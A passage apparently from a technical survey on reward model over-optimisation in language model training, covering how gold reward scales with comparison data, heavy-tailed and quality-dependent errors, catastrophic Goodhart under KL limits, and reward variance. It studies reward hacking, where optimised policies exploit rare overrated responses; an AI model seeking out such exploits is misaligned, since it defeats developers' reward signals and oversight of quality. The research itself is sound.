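Choosing each pair after seeing the earlier labels would instead increase the number of responses that a given number of comparisons can rank. With noiseless labels, an ordinary sorting algorithm could rank more than 20,000 responses, rather than 774, with 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work.

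### What more data buys, and where to stop

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, increases √(log M) by only 40%. Doubling M from there adds another 2.7%. Doubling √(log M) requires raising M to the fourth power, which would mean going from 600 comparisons to 130 billion.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of K ~ log(pM), which for best-of-N means drawing about pM responses. The policy misses some of the possible gain if K grows more slowly, and they warn that faster growth risks over-optimisation.

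This advice is hard to apply because nobody has measured p for a real dataset. The theory also leaves the right K uncertain. The construction behind the lower bound stops improving at log(p√(2M)), which can be far below log(pM). With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the two values are 1.5 and 6.9, so the best N could be anywhere from about 4 to 1,000.

The theorem also does not imply that exceeding the budget does harm. The proxy in the lower-bound proof is the posterior mean, which is the average gold reward of a response given all the labels. For any policy that chooses responses using only the labels and the prompt, the average posterior mean equals the average gold reward. Raising one therefore raises the other, so in theory gold reward plateaus rather than falls once the budget exceeds log(pM). The warning about over-optimisation comes from experience with ordinary reward models, which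 are not posterior means.

RL training also gains less from a given number of nats than the formula suggests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the largest possible gain at each divergence using only responses from the reference policy, and about 1,000 per prompt were usually enough. They tested several methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model and on safety prompts with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-N came close to the largest possible gain at every divergence, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt) fell well short. They measured gains with the same reward model throughout, so errors in a proxy can't explain the difference. An RL run that moves log(pM) nats from the reference policy will probably gain less than best-of-N would at the same divergence.

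### The experiments

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the reference policy was a 4-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations, about a third of them on coding. For each prompt they formed 300 separate pairs from 600 responses, giving 300,000 comparisons.

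They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, making a single pass through the data. In one version, the response with the higher gold reward always won. In the other, they drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and the response with the lower gold reward won 33.6% of the comparisons.

They tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They optimised against each proxy by best-of-N, with N up to 8,192 (8.0 nats), and by the exponential tilt, which they approximated by reweighting the same responses. They then fitted a + b · f(M), with four choices of f, to the peak gains in gold reward of ten proxies. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gain that the fitted curve explains, for seven of the ten settings.

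| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | noiseless | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noiseless | tilt | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | tilt | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
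| 1.7 billion | noisy | tilt | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | noiseless | tilt | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the other three settings, all with noiseless labels, the √(log M) fit had an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy under both methods and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter proxy under best-of-N. No runs with the largest proxy used noisy labels.

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. Both were easy to rule out, because no proxy can find a response better than the best of 8,192, so growth had to slow eventually.

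The main alternative to √(log M) is log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well with noiseless labels and slightly better with noisy ones, and the statistical tests could not distinguish between the two forms. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests favoured √(log M) under both methods, with adjusted p-values below 0.05.

log M and √(log M) are hard to tell apart for M between 600 and 300,000. If the true law were exactly log M, fitting √(log M) to ten evenly spaced points in that range would still give an R² of about 0.998.

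A third possibility is that the peak gain approaches a ceiling, with the gap shrinking as a small negative power of M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a ceiling minus a multiple of M^(−0.05) has nearly the same shape as √(log M). The coverage argument gives a curve of this kind because its best regret falls like M^(−s/3), and an exponent of 0.05 would correspond to s of about 0.15. Aouad and colleagues did not test this form, so their data are compatible with both a slowly converging reward model and a shortage of known responses.

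### How far the fits support the theory

The fits cover only the height of the peak, so they don't test the advice to let K grow like log(pM), which concerns the N at which the peak occurs. They also include a free intercept, a, that the theory doesn't have, so the rise in gold reward could be larger or smaller than the 40% rise in √(log M), depending on a.

The limit on N may have affected the curve's shape. If a proxy trained on a lot of data would have peaked beyond N = 8,192, the experiment recorded only the proxy's best result up to that point. This would lower the values at large M and bend the curve downwards, which would favour √(log M) over log M. If p were close to 1, the theory's upper limit from the data would exceed the grid's 8 nats above about 1,500 comparisons.

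The larger datasets also had more prompts and longer training runs. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the smallest proxy run made a single update and the largest made 500. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts or from longer training. A dataset of 300,000 prompts with one comparison each might give a quite different curve.

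There is a deeper mismatch between the theory and the experiment. None of the responses to the test prompts appeared in the training data. If rewards were independent across responses, the training labels would carry no information about these ones, and no proxy could produce a gain. The proxies did produce gains, so they must have generalised from features that responses share.

The theory could still apply if each "response" in it is treated as a type of response, such as a clear explanation with a worked example. Marklund and colleagues extend their theorem in this way, assuming that rewards are equal within a group of outcomes and independent between groups. Different pairs of texts can then serve as repeated comparisons of the same two types, which would also remove the limit of 0.56σ. This reading is plausible, but nobody has identified such types or counted how many a dataset contains.

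The opposite assumption, that the reward is a weighted sum of shared features, gives a very different curve. With 4,000 features, 100,000 comparisons and a gold reward with a standard deviation of 1, ε² is about 0.08. The proxy's correlation with the gold reward is then 0.96, so if the features are normally distributed, best-of-N achieves 96% of the largest possible gain at any N. Ten times more data would raise this to 99.6%. After that, more comparisons would hardly help, and the data would not limit K. The measured gains are hard to reconcile with such early saturation, because they follow a curve close to √(log M), which is still rising at 300,000 comparisons. Real reward models seem to keep learning about less common features even after many comparisons, which neither assumption describes well.

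The assumption of normally distributed rewards matters less for the fits. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold rewards for four test prompts and found a longer tail of low scores than of high ones in all four. The fits were close even though these rewards were not normal, but the constant in the theorem need not apply to them. The experiments used no human labels or RL training, which the paper leaves to future work.

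Earlier experiments agree that more data supports more optimisation, but not on a formula. Gao and colleagues found almost no benefit below about 2,000 comparisons, whereas the fits of Aouad and colleagues start at 600 and make such a threshold seem unlikely. This may be because the 2026 proxies started from much stronger language models. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, which trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 examples, gold reward declined more clearly when the proxies had less data or noisier labels. But even with a large dataset, gold reward sometimes started falling as soon as N increased.

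Label noise can shift the stopping point substantially. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% label noise made best-of-N worse beyond N = 16, or 1.8 nats. The kind of noise probably matters as much as the amount. Under the Bradley–Terry model, most labels that favour the worse response fall on pairs of similar quality, where a mistake does little harm. Random flips, like those in Coste and colleagues' experiments, reverse clear preferences just as often as close ones. A budget that depends only on M, or on M and p, ignores this difference.

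## When does true quality fall, and when does it only level off?

The gold reward may keep rising for as long as the proxy reward does, level off, or peak and fall. Which of these happens depends on the shape of the reward model's errors and which responses they affect, neither of which the mean squared error ε² measures.

### Normal noise never causes a decline

Let X be the gold reward of a random response from the reference policy and Z the reward model's error, so that the proxy reward is U = X + Z. Suppose X and Z are independent and normally distributed. To predict X from U, choose the slope b that leaves the remainder X − bU uncorrelated with U:

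b = Cov(X, U) / Var(U) = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

For normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so U carries no information about the remainder. It follows that

E[X | U = u] = E[X] + b · (u − E[U]).

This is the shortfall of regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately when the gold reward is normally distributed and the noise stays within a narrow range, whatever its distribution.

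If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, the slope is 0.8. Best-of-100 then raises the average proxy reward by 2.80 and the gold reward by 2.24. At N = 10,000 the gains are 4.31 and 3.45. The gap between proxy and gold widens as N grows, but the gold reward never falls.

More data makes the line steeper. In the linear example with 4,000 features, ε² is roughly 8,000/M for M comparisons, so the slope is M/(M + 8,000). The slope is 0.56 for 10,000 comparisons, 0.93 for 100,000 and 0.99 for a million. If ε² fell only like M^(−1/7), one of the slow neural rates, the slope would be 0.84 at 100,000 comparisons and 0.88 at a million (with the constant set to 1). In this model, the convergence rate determines how much of the proxy's gain is real, but true quality has no peak.

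### How the tail of the noise decides

The noise can also have a different shape while remaining independent of quality. A response that scores u might have a gold reward of 1 and noise of u − 1, or a gold reward of 0 and noise of u. If p is the density of the noise, the ratio p(u − 1)/p(u) is how many times more likely a score of u is when the gold reward is 1 than when it is 0. The table gives this ratio for three kinds of noise, all with a variance of 0.25.

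| Noise | u = 2 | u = 3 | u = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 400 | 22,000 | about 10^18 |
| Exponential | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law, density falling like 1/z⁴ | 16 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

With normal noise, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality. With exponential noise, the evidence stops getting stronger. With power-law noise, it gets weaker, and the likelihood ratio approaches 1, the value at which the score carries no information about quality.

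El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove what follows from this when the gold reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Exponential noise with mean 1/λ produces a plateau. Once the proxy score exceeds 1, the expected gold reward stays at

1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ.

If the noise has a mean of 0.1, true quality levels off at 0.90. Only the top 10% of responses score above 1, so there is little to gain beyond about ten draws. The plateau is below the maximum by roughly the mean of the noise. If more data shrinks the noise, the plateau rises, and true quality still does not decline.

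When the noise follows a power law, true quality rises and then falls back to the average of an unoptimised policy. The table shows a case where the noise z is at least 0.1 and its density falls as 1/z⁴.

| Proxy score | Share of responses scoring at least this | Expected gold reward at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 20 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1 in 89,000 | 0.57 |
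| 11 | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.53 |

The expected gold reward peaks at a score of 1.1. Above that, most responses get their score by luck, and their average quality falls back towards 0.5.

Suppose a hundred times more data makes all the noise ten times smaller, as it would if squared error fell as 1/M. The peak rises to 0.995 and moves from the top 5% of responses to the top 0.5%. A developer could then use about ten times as many draws, or 2.3 more nats, before true quality declines, but it would still decline eventually. The safe amount of optimisation, in nats, grows with the logarithm of M, as it does under the worst-case coverage bounds, although here the errors are pure chance.

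A high correlation between proxy and gold gives little protection against this kind of noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller share of responses than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation over all responses, can be counterproductive. By this rule, the limit is the top 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. With normal noise, a correlation of 0.9 is enough for any amount of selection. Their rule is only an order-of-magnitude estimate: for the noise in the table it gives the top 30%, but true quality peaks at the top 5%.

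Whether true quality falls also depends on the tail of the gold reward. When both gold reward and noise follow power laws and the gold reward has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between score and gold reward among top scorers approaches 1. An extreme score then most likely reflects extreme quality. This seems unlikely to help a chatbot, since one good answer to an ordinary question can't be a thousand times better than another.

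### Heavy tails defeat a KL limit

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether RL with a KL penalty is safer than best-of-N depends on the tail of the error. Best-of-N always selects the response with the highest score, whereas the KL penalty penalises shifts towards rare responses.

They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. For any such distribution of proxy reward, they prove that some policy has an average proxy reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence below any chosen number. The construction moves a probability of c/t onto responses that score above t. This adds at least about c to the average proxy reward and costs roughly

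(c/t) · log(1/P(U > t))

nats. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost tends to zero as t increases.

Suppose the tail is P(U > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy gives an extreme response 1% of the time, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, it gives one 0.01% of the time, and the divergence is 0.0024 nats. The average proxy reward rises by about 15 in both cases. With an exponential tail, the divergence would be about 10 nats whatever the value of t, and with a normal tail it would grow with t.

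The gold reward barely moves. If it is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling √(2K) limits the gain to 0.07 when K is 0.0024 nats. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", in which proxy reward grows without limit while true quality is no better than the reference policy's. "Catastrophic" here means that the whole benefit is lost, though the policy doesn't have to become worse than it was at the start. Their theorem covers language models because a model generates text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

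With light-tailed error that is independent of quality, the KL penalty works as intended. The exponential tilt weights a response by

exp((X + Z)/β) = exp(X/β) · exp(Z/β).

When X and Z are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of X. The policy therefore achieves the same gold reward as one optimised against a perfect reward model at the same β, and the noise only adds to the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the gold reward has no upper limit, it grows without limit as β approaches zero. If Z has a heavy tail, the argument fails because the average of exp(Z/β) is infinite and the tilt doesn't exist.

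They find the same contrast without any KL penalty, when the optimiser accepts only responses that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward returns to its starting value if the noise is heavy-tailed enough, but grows without limit if the noise is light-tailed enough.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cover the range between these cases in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Their parameter θ describes tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), so θ is 2 for normal tails, 1 for exponential ones and below 1 for heavy ones. The highest of N scores grows at most like (log N)^(1/θ). Going from 100 draws to 10,000 doubles log N, which multiplies this bound by 1.4 at θ = 2 and by 4 at θ = 1/2. They also prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite where a KL limit does not. One version of Rényi divergence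 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C. In the example with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats, C is about 10 million, so even a loose limit on C would rule that policy out.

These theorems prove that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary RL would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still raise true quality. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is large, the easiest way to increase it further may be to make rare exploits more extreme and let ordinary answers get worse.

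### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

A reward model reads texts of limited length, so it has a finite number of possible inputs and a highest possible score. As Kwa and colleagues point out, its scores therefore can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. They can still behave as if they were over the range that an optimiser reaches, if the lead in score grows faster than the logarithm of a response's rarity.

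Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Scores were roughly normally distributed for the Llama texts and for the smaller model's random sequences. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for what a language model writes.

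They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores under Starling. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, and its probability under the chat model was about e^(−1340). A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. It is weaker evidence against rare flaws, because a sample of 16,000 texts is unlikely to contain anything much rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The plots also show only the scores, not the errors. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely, but a heavy tail in the errors could in principle cancel one in the gold reward.

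If heavy-tailed error is capped and independent of quality, the ideal exponential tilt never makes quality fall, but it can use almost all of its KL divergence to favour responses with inflated scores. Suppose one response in a billion gets a score 1,000 points too high, independently of its quality, and the gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 40, the tilt produces these responses 99% of the time, which takes about 20 nats of KL divergence from the original policy. The gold reward rises by 0.025, whereas the same divergence with a perfect reward model could have raised it by more than 6. Lowering β further would still raise the gold reward.

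If neural reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, the theorems predict no over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, perhaps because high-error responses have features that people dislike. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones. Independence is the least plausible assumption in this literature for a neural network. A text's features influence both its quality and its score, so a model that overrates length makes its largest errors on padded answers.

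### When the error depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues give an example of what can happen when the reward model's error depends on the gold reward. The gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. When it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise the error is zero. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of the gold reward.

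Selection still goes wrong. Of all responses, 37% have a proxy score above 1, and their average gold reward is 0.74. Only 3% score above 3.5, and their average is 0.31. Mediocre responses with lucky errors have crowded out the good ones, at a level of selection that best-of-30 would reach. At much higher thresholds the average slowly rises towards 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but among the mediocre responses those with a gold reward near 1 need the least luck, so they dominate in the end.)

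Here more data can remove the decline. If the standard deviation of the error fell from 2 to 0.5, which takes 16 times as many comparisons at a 1/M rate, errors would no longer lift mediocre responses to high scores, and the gold reward would keep rising.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average gold reward can go to minus infinity as selection becomes stricter. In their worst case, the error again averages zero at every level of quality, and its variance is also constant. The only difference is that the error has a thicker tail for worse responses. A developer who measured the reward model's bias and variance separately for good and bad responses would not detect the problem.

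Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine dependence more systematically. They first let the gold reward and the error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among responses with a proxy score above a high threshold m, the expected gold reward is close to

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This is the regression slope from before with the covariance added. As long as the gold reward varies more than the error, the slope is positive and the gold reward does not fall. The correlation between proxy and gold among the selected responses still tends to zero, so the reward model could hardly rank the responses it scores highest. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because the gold reward keeps rising.

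They conclude that a positive covariance makes matters worse because it lowers the expected gold reward at a given proxy score. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope of expected gold reward against proxy score is 0.71 at c = 0.25 and 1 at c = −0.25. At a given N, however, best-of-N does better with the positive covariance. It achieves 94% of the largest possible gain when c is 0.25 and 87% when it is −0.25, because exaggerating real differences makes them easier to distinguish from the noise.

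Their second example is the surprising one. The gold reward is exponential, and the error follows a power law whose size depends on quality, with the largest errors on the worst responses. For a high threshold m, the average gold reward of the selected responses is about

(η/m)^(b−1),

where η is the smallest possible error and b is now the exponent of the power law. A larger b means a lighter tail, so the gold reward falls faster when the tail is lighter. With η = 1 and a threshold of 30, the average is about 0.001 for b = 3 and 0.00004 for b = 4.

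This result is much less surprising if one measures optimisation by the number of draws, N, instead of by the score. The share of responses that score above m is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so far enough into the tail, the average gold reward equals the share selected, whatever the exponent. The two tails therefore do equal harm for the same N. The lighter tail does more harm at a given score only because far fewer responses reach that score. The example is still a good reason not to judge a reward model by its tail alone, because the damage comes from the link between large errors and low quality.

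### Errors among the highest scores

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much more errors matter among high scores than among low ones under the exponential tilt. It assumes that the gold rewards of the reference policy's responses are uniform between 0 and 1, and that the proxy reward is a function f of the gold reward with the same distribution. The reward model can then put responses in the wrong order but can't change the overall distribution of scores.

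Under these assumptions the KL divergence depends only on β and not on the errors. The expected gold reward is

∫ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and f⁻¹(u) is the gold reward of a response that scores u. The weight on each score grows exponentially. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half less than 1%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare reward models that rank some share of the responses in exactly the reverse order. The table applies their formula to four cases. Without optimisation, the gold reward is 0.50.

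| Ranking by the proxy | 0.4 nats | 1.3 nats | 2.0 nats | 2.9 nats | 3.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Top 10% reversed | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Top 50% reversed | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Worst 90% reversed | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

When the reward model reverses the ranking of the worst 90% of responses, light optimisation slightly harms the policy, but by 3 nats the policy is almost as good as with a perfect ranking. When it reverses the ranking of the top half, nearly all the gain disappears. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the best responses. They also find that ranking roughly the top 40% correctly is nearly enough for the best possible result, however the rest are ranked.

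The size of the decline depends on how many responses are out of order. If the top 10% are reversed, the gold reward falls from about 0.92 towards 0.90, which many developers would not notice. The weight in the formula depends on the proxy score, not true quality, so ranking a terrible response at the very top counts as heavily as confusing two excellent ones. Reversing the worst 90% is harmless at high divergence only because those responses all stay below the top 10%.

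This implies that collecting comparisons between mediocre responses does little to improve a strongly optimised policy. Excellent responses are rare under the reference policy, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose scoring by written rubrics, a method meant to learn from responses that stronger models wrote.

Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate how much the source of the labels can matter. Their model of rare, overrated outputs has K distinct bad outputs with a total probability of p, and a label corrects only the score of the output it applies to. Fixing the problem takes on the order of (K/p) · log K labels if the labelled outputs are drawn from the reference policy, but only about 2K · log K if they are drawn from a distribution that favours outputs the optimised policy might produce.

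With 100 bad outputs and p = 1 in 10,000, even 700,000 labels from the reference policy would very probably leave enough errors for strong optimisation to exploit. About 1,500 well-placed labels would correct all the errors. The difference is this large because labels on one bad output teach the reward model nothing about another. A reward model that generalised from features the bad outputs share would need far fewer labels from either source.

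### Trade-offs between good qualities

Over-optimisation can occur without rare errors or any noise if the reward model gives slightly wrong weights to two real virtues and a policy can't fully achieve both.

Suppose an answer of limited length divides its space between accuracy, a, and friendliness, f, with a + f at most 1. The gold reward is 2a + f, but the reward model has learned a proxy reward of a + 2f. Starting from an answer with neither, the optimiser raises both, friendliness twice as fast as accuracy. It reaches the length limit at a = 1/3 and f = 2/3, where the gold reward is 1.33 and the proxy reward is 1.67. It can then raise the proxy reward only by replacing accuracy with friendliness. By the time it reaches a = 0 and f = 1, the proxy reward has risen to 2 and the gold reward has fallen to 1.

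*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy reward can eventually lower the true reward in decision problems with finitely many states and actions. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Optimisation moves in the proxy's direction until it meets a face, then slides along it. If the angle between the proxy and true reward is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises at first. It may start to fall at each later change of direction, but this is less likely when the angle is small.

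The experiments used grid worlds, random decision problems and tree-shaped ones, with pairs of random reward functions at varying angles. The true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on the choice of problems, so it isn't an estimate for language models, but it shows that the effect can occur without specially constructed problems.

The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If the angle is at most θ, optimisation should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example about answers, this means stopping at the length limit. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it has to be safe for every reward function within the angle, and it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of problem. Calculating the distances exactly would also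 be infeasible for a language model.

More data has a different effect here than in the heavy-tailed case. Once the reward model gives accuracy even slightly more weight than friendliness, the optimiser moves the other way along the limit and ends at the best possible answer. Optimising fully then causes no loss, even if some error remains, because the proxy and gold rewards are highest at the same extreme.

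### When more samples keep helping

In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) find a similar threshold in a model of best-of-N that they solve mathematically. The trained model predicts a number by making guesses that are normally distributed around its own estimate, and a judge scores each guess by how close it is to the judge's own target. A strict judge picks the highest-scoring guess. A more lenient judge picks at random, and a "temperature" controls how strongly it favours higher scores.

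With a strict judge, more draws bring the selected answer closer to the judge's target, whether or not that target is correct. Suppose the guesses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correct answer is 1. If the judge's target is also 1, the mean squared error falls like 8.5/N², so it is below 0.001 at N = 100. If the judge's target is 3, the error falls from 2 with a single draw to about 0.5 at N = 5, then rises to 2.4 at N = 100 and approaches 4. The first few draws help because the selected guess tends to move from 0 towards 3 as N grows, and it passes the correct answer along the way.

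In this example, a rough calculation puts the boundary between these cases at the point where the judge's target is about 0.37 too high. If the target is further off than that, true quality eventually falls as the number of draws grows, and if it is closer, the error levels off at the square of the judge's mistake. More training data for the judge would therefore first raise the best N, then remove the decline, and after that only lower the level at which the error settles.

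Halder and Pehlevan show that the region where more draws always help shrinks as the judge becomes stricter. So for a given N and an imperfect judge, there can be a best temperature, at which selection uses the scores without relying on them completely. They also find that with a lenient judge, the ideal target lies slightly beyond the correct answer, to compensate for the bias in the trained model's guesses.

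Halder and Pehlevan checked the predictions on school mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce the answers. When a 7-billion-parameter general model judged them with a simple prompt, errors were lowest at a particular number of samples and a particular temperature. A more detailed prompt made the judge more reliable and lowered the best temperature, but hardly changed the best number of samples. With a specialised judge that checks each step of the reasoning, errors fell almost steadily as the number of samples grew. Halder and Pehlevan describe the agreement between predictions and results as qualitative. Their theoretical model treats a judge's mistake as a consistent shift of the target, so it can't represent a judge that is right about nearly everything but badly wrong about a few strange answers.

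## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Measuring accuracy takes less work than a full test, which requires training a policy against the reward model and then evaluating the policy. This shortcut relies on the assumption that a more accurate reward model can support more optimisation.

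The assumption would be correct if a reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out what accuracy should predict in that case. They leave the answer as an integral, but it has a simple form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√b) / π,

where b is the expected rise in gold reward for each point of proxy reward. An accuracy of 60% means that b is 0.10, 75% means 0.50, and 90% means 0.90. Two reward models with the same accuracy would therefore yield the same gain.

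To test this, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold. For each pair, they calculated the ratio of the gain from optimising against the proxy to the gain from optimising against the gold model directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate proxies therefore tended to produce better policies, but policies optimised against equally accurate reward models could differ a lot. The gold reward hardly fell under any proxy with one gold model, but fell under nearly all of them with another.

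### Correct rankings with small gaps

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but RL also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that RL is slow whenever a reward model gives nearly the same score to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The paper measures this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two random responses.

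The reason lies in how RL changes the weights. Leaving out the KL penalty, each step follows the average, over the policy's responses, of

(r(x, y) − average score for x) · ∇ log π(y|x).

The second factor is the direction that makes response y more probable, and the first sets how far to go in that direction. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the first factor is close to zero for each of them, and so is the average of the product. The objective is then flat, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly change the average score. A response with a very different score adds little to the average of the product if the policy almost never produces it.

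A flat start would matter little if the slope soon became steeper. Most of the proof goes into ruling this out, by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. The theorem states that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the gold reward, is at least of the order of

V^(−1/3),

where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

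Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time, and the reward model scores the better one higher by 0.01 instead of 1. The reward model still ranks them correctly, but in a simple model of RL without a penalty, the policy takes 100 times as long to reach the same preference for the better answer. With a KL penalty, dividing every reward gap by 100 has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the penalty coefficient β by 100, so the policy also settles much closer to the reference policy.

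A developer could fix this by multiplying all the scores by 100. Rescaling helps less when other responses already take up most of the range. For example, a reward model might use nearly all of its range to separate gibberish from fluent text, while the policy writes only fluent text.

A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the gold reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises fast. The inaccurate one gives a single good response a far higher score than everything else and ranks the rest in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it would rank about 0.2% of pairs correctly, yet the policy would quickly learn to give the good response, provided it was not too rare to begin with. The proof assumes that each response has its own adjustable parameter, which is not true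 of a language model.

Razin and colleagues also prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's responses well but give nearly equal scores to another's. Best-of-N avoids these problems because it uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

### Experiments with reward variance

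Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own responses and comparisons between responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing their order. The table gives their measurements, with all scores put on the same scale.

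| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold model with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
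| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Over six passes of RL on the prompts, the gold reward rose much more slowly under the perfectly accurate model with small gaps than under less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated positively with reward variance (0.83) and negatively with accuracy, both on the policy's responses (−0.28) and on the dataset's responses (−0.51). An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

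The negative correlations depend heavily on the sixth reward model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow. The five trained reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered for them. Six reward models are also very few for estimating a correlation.

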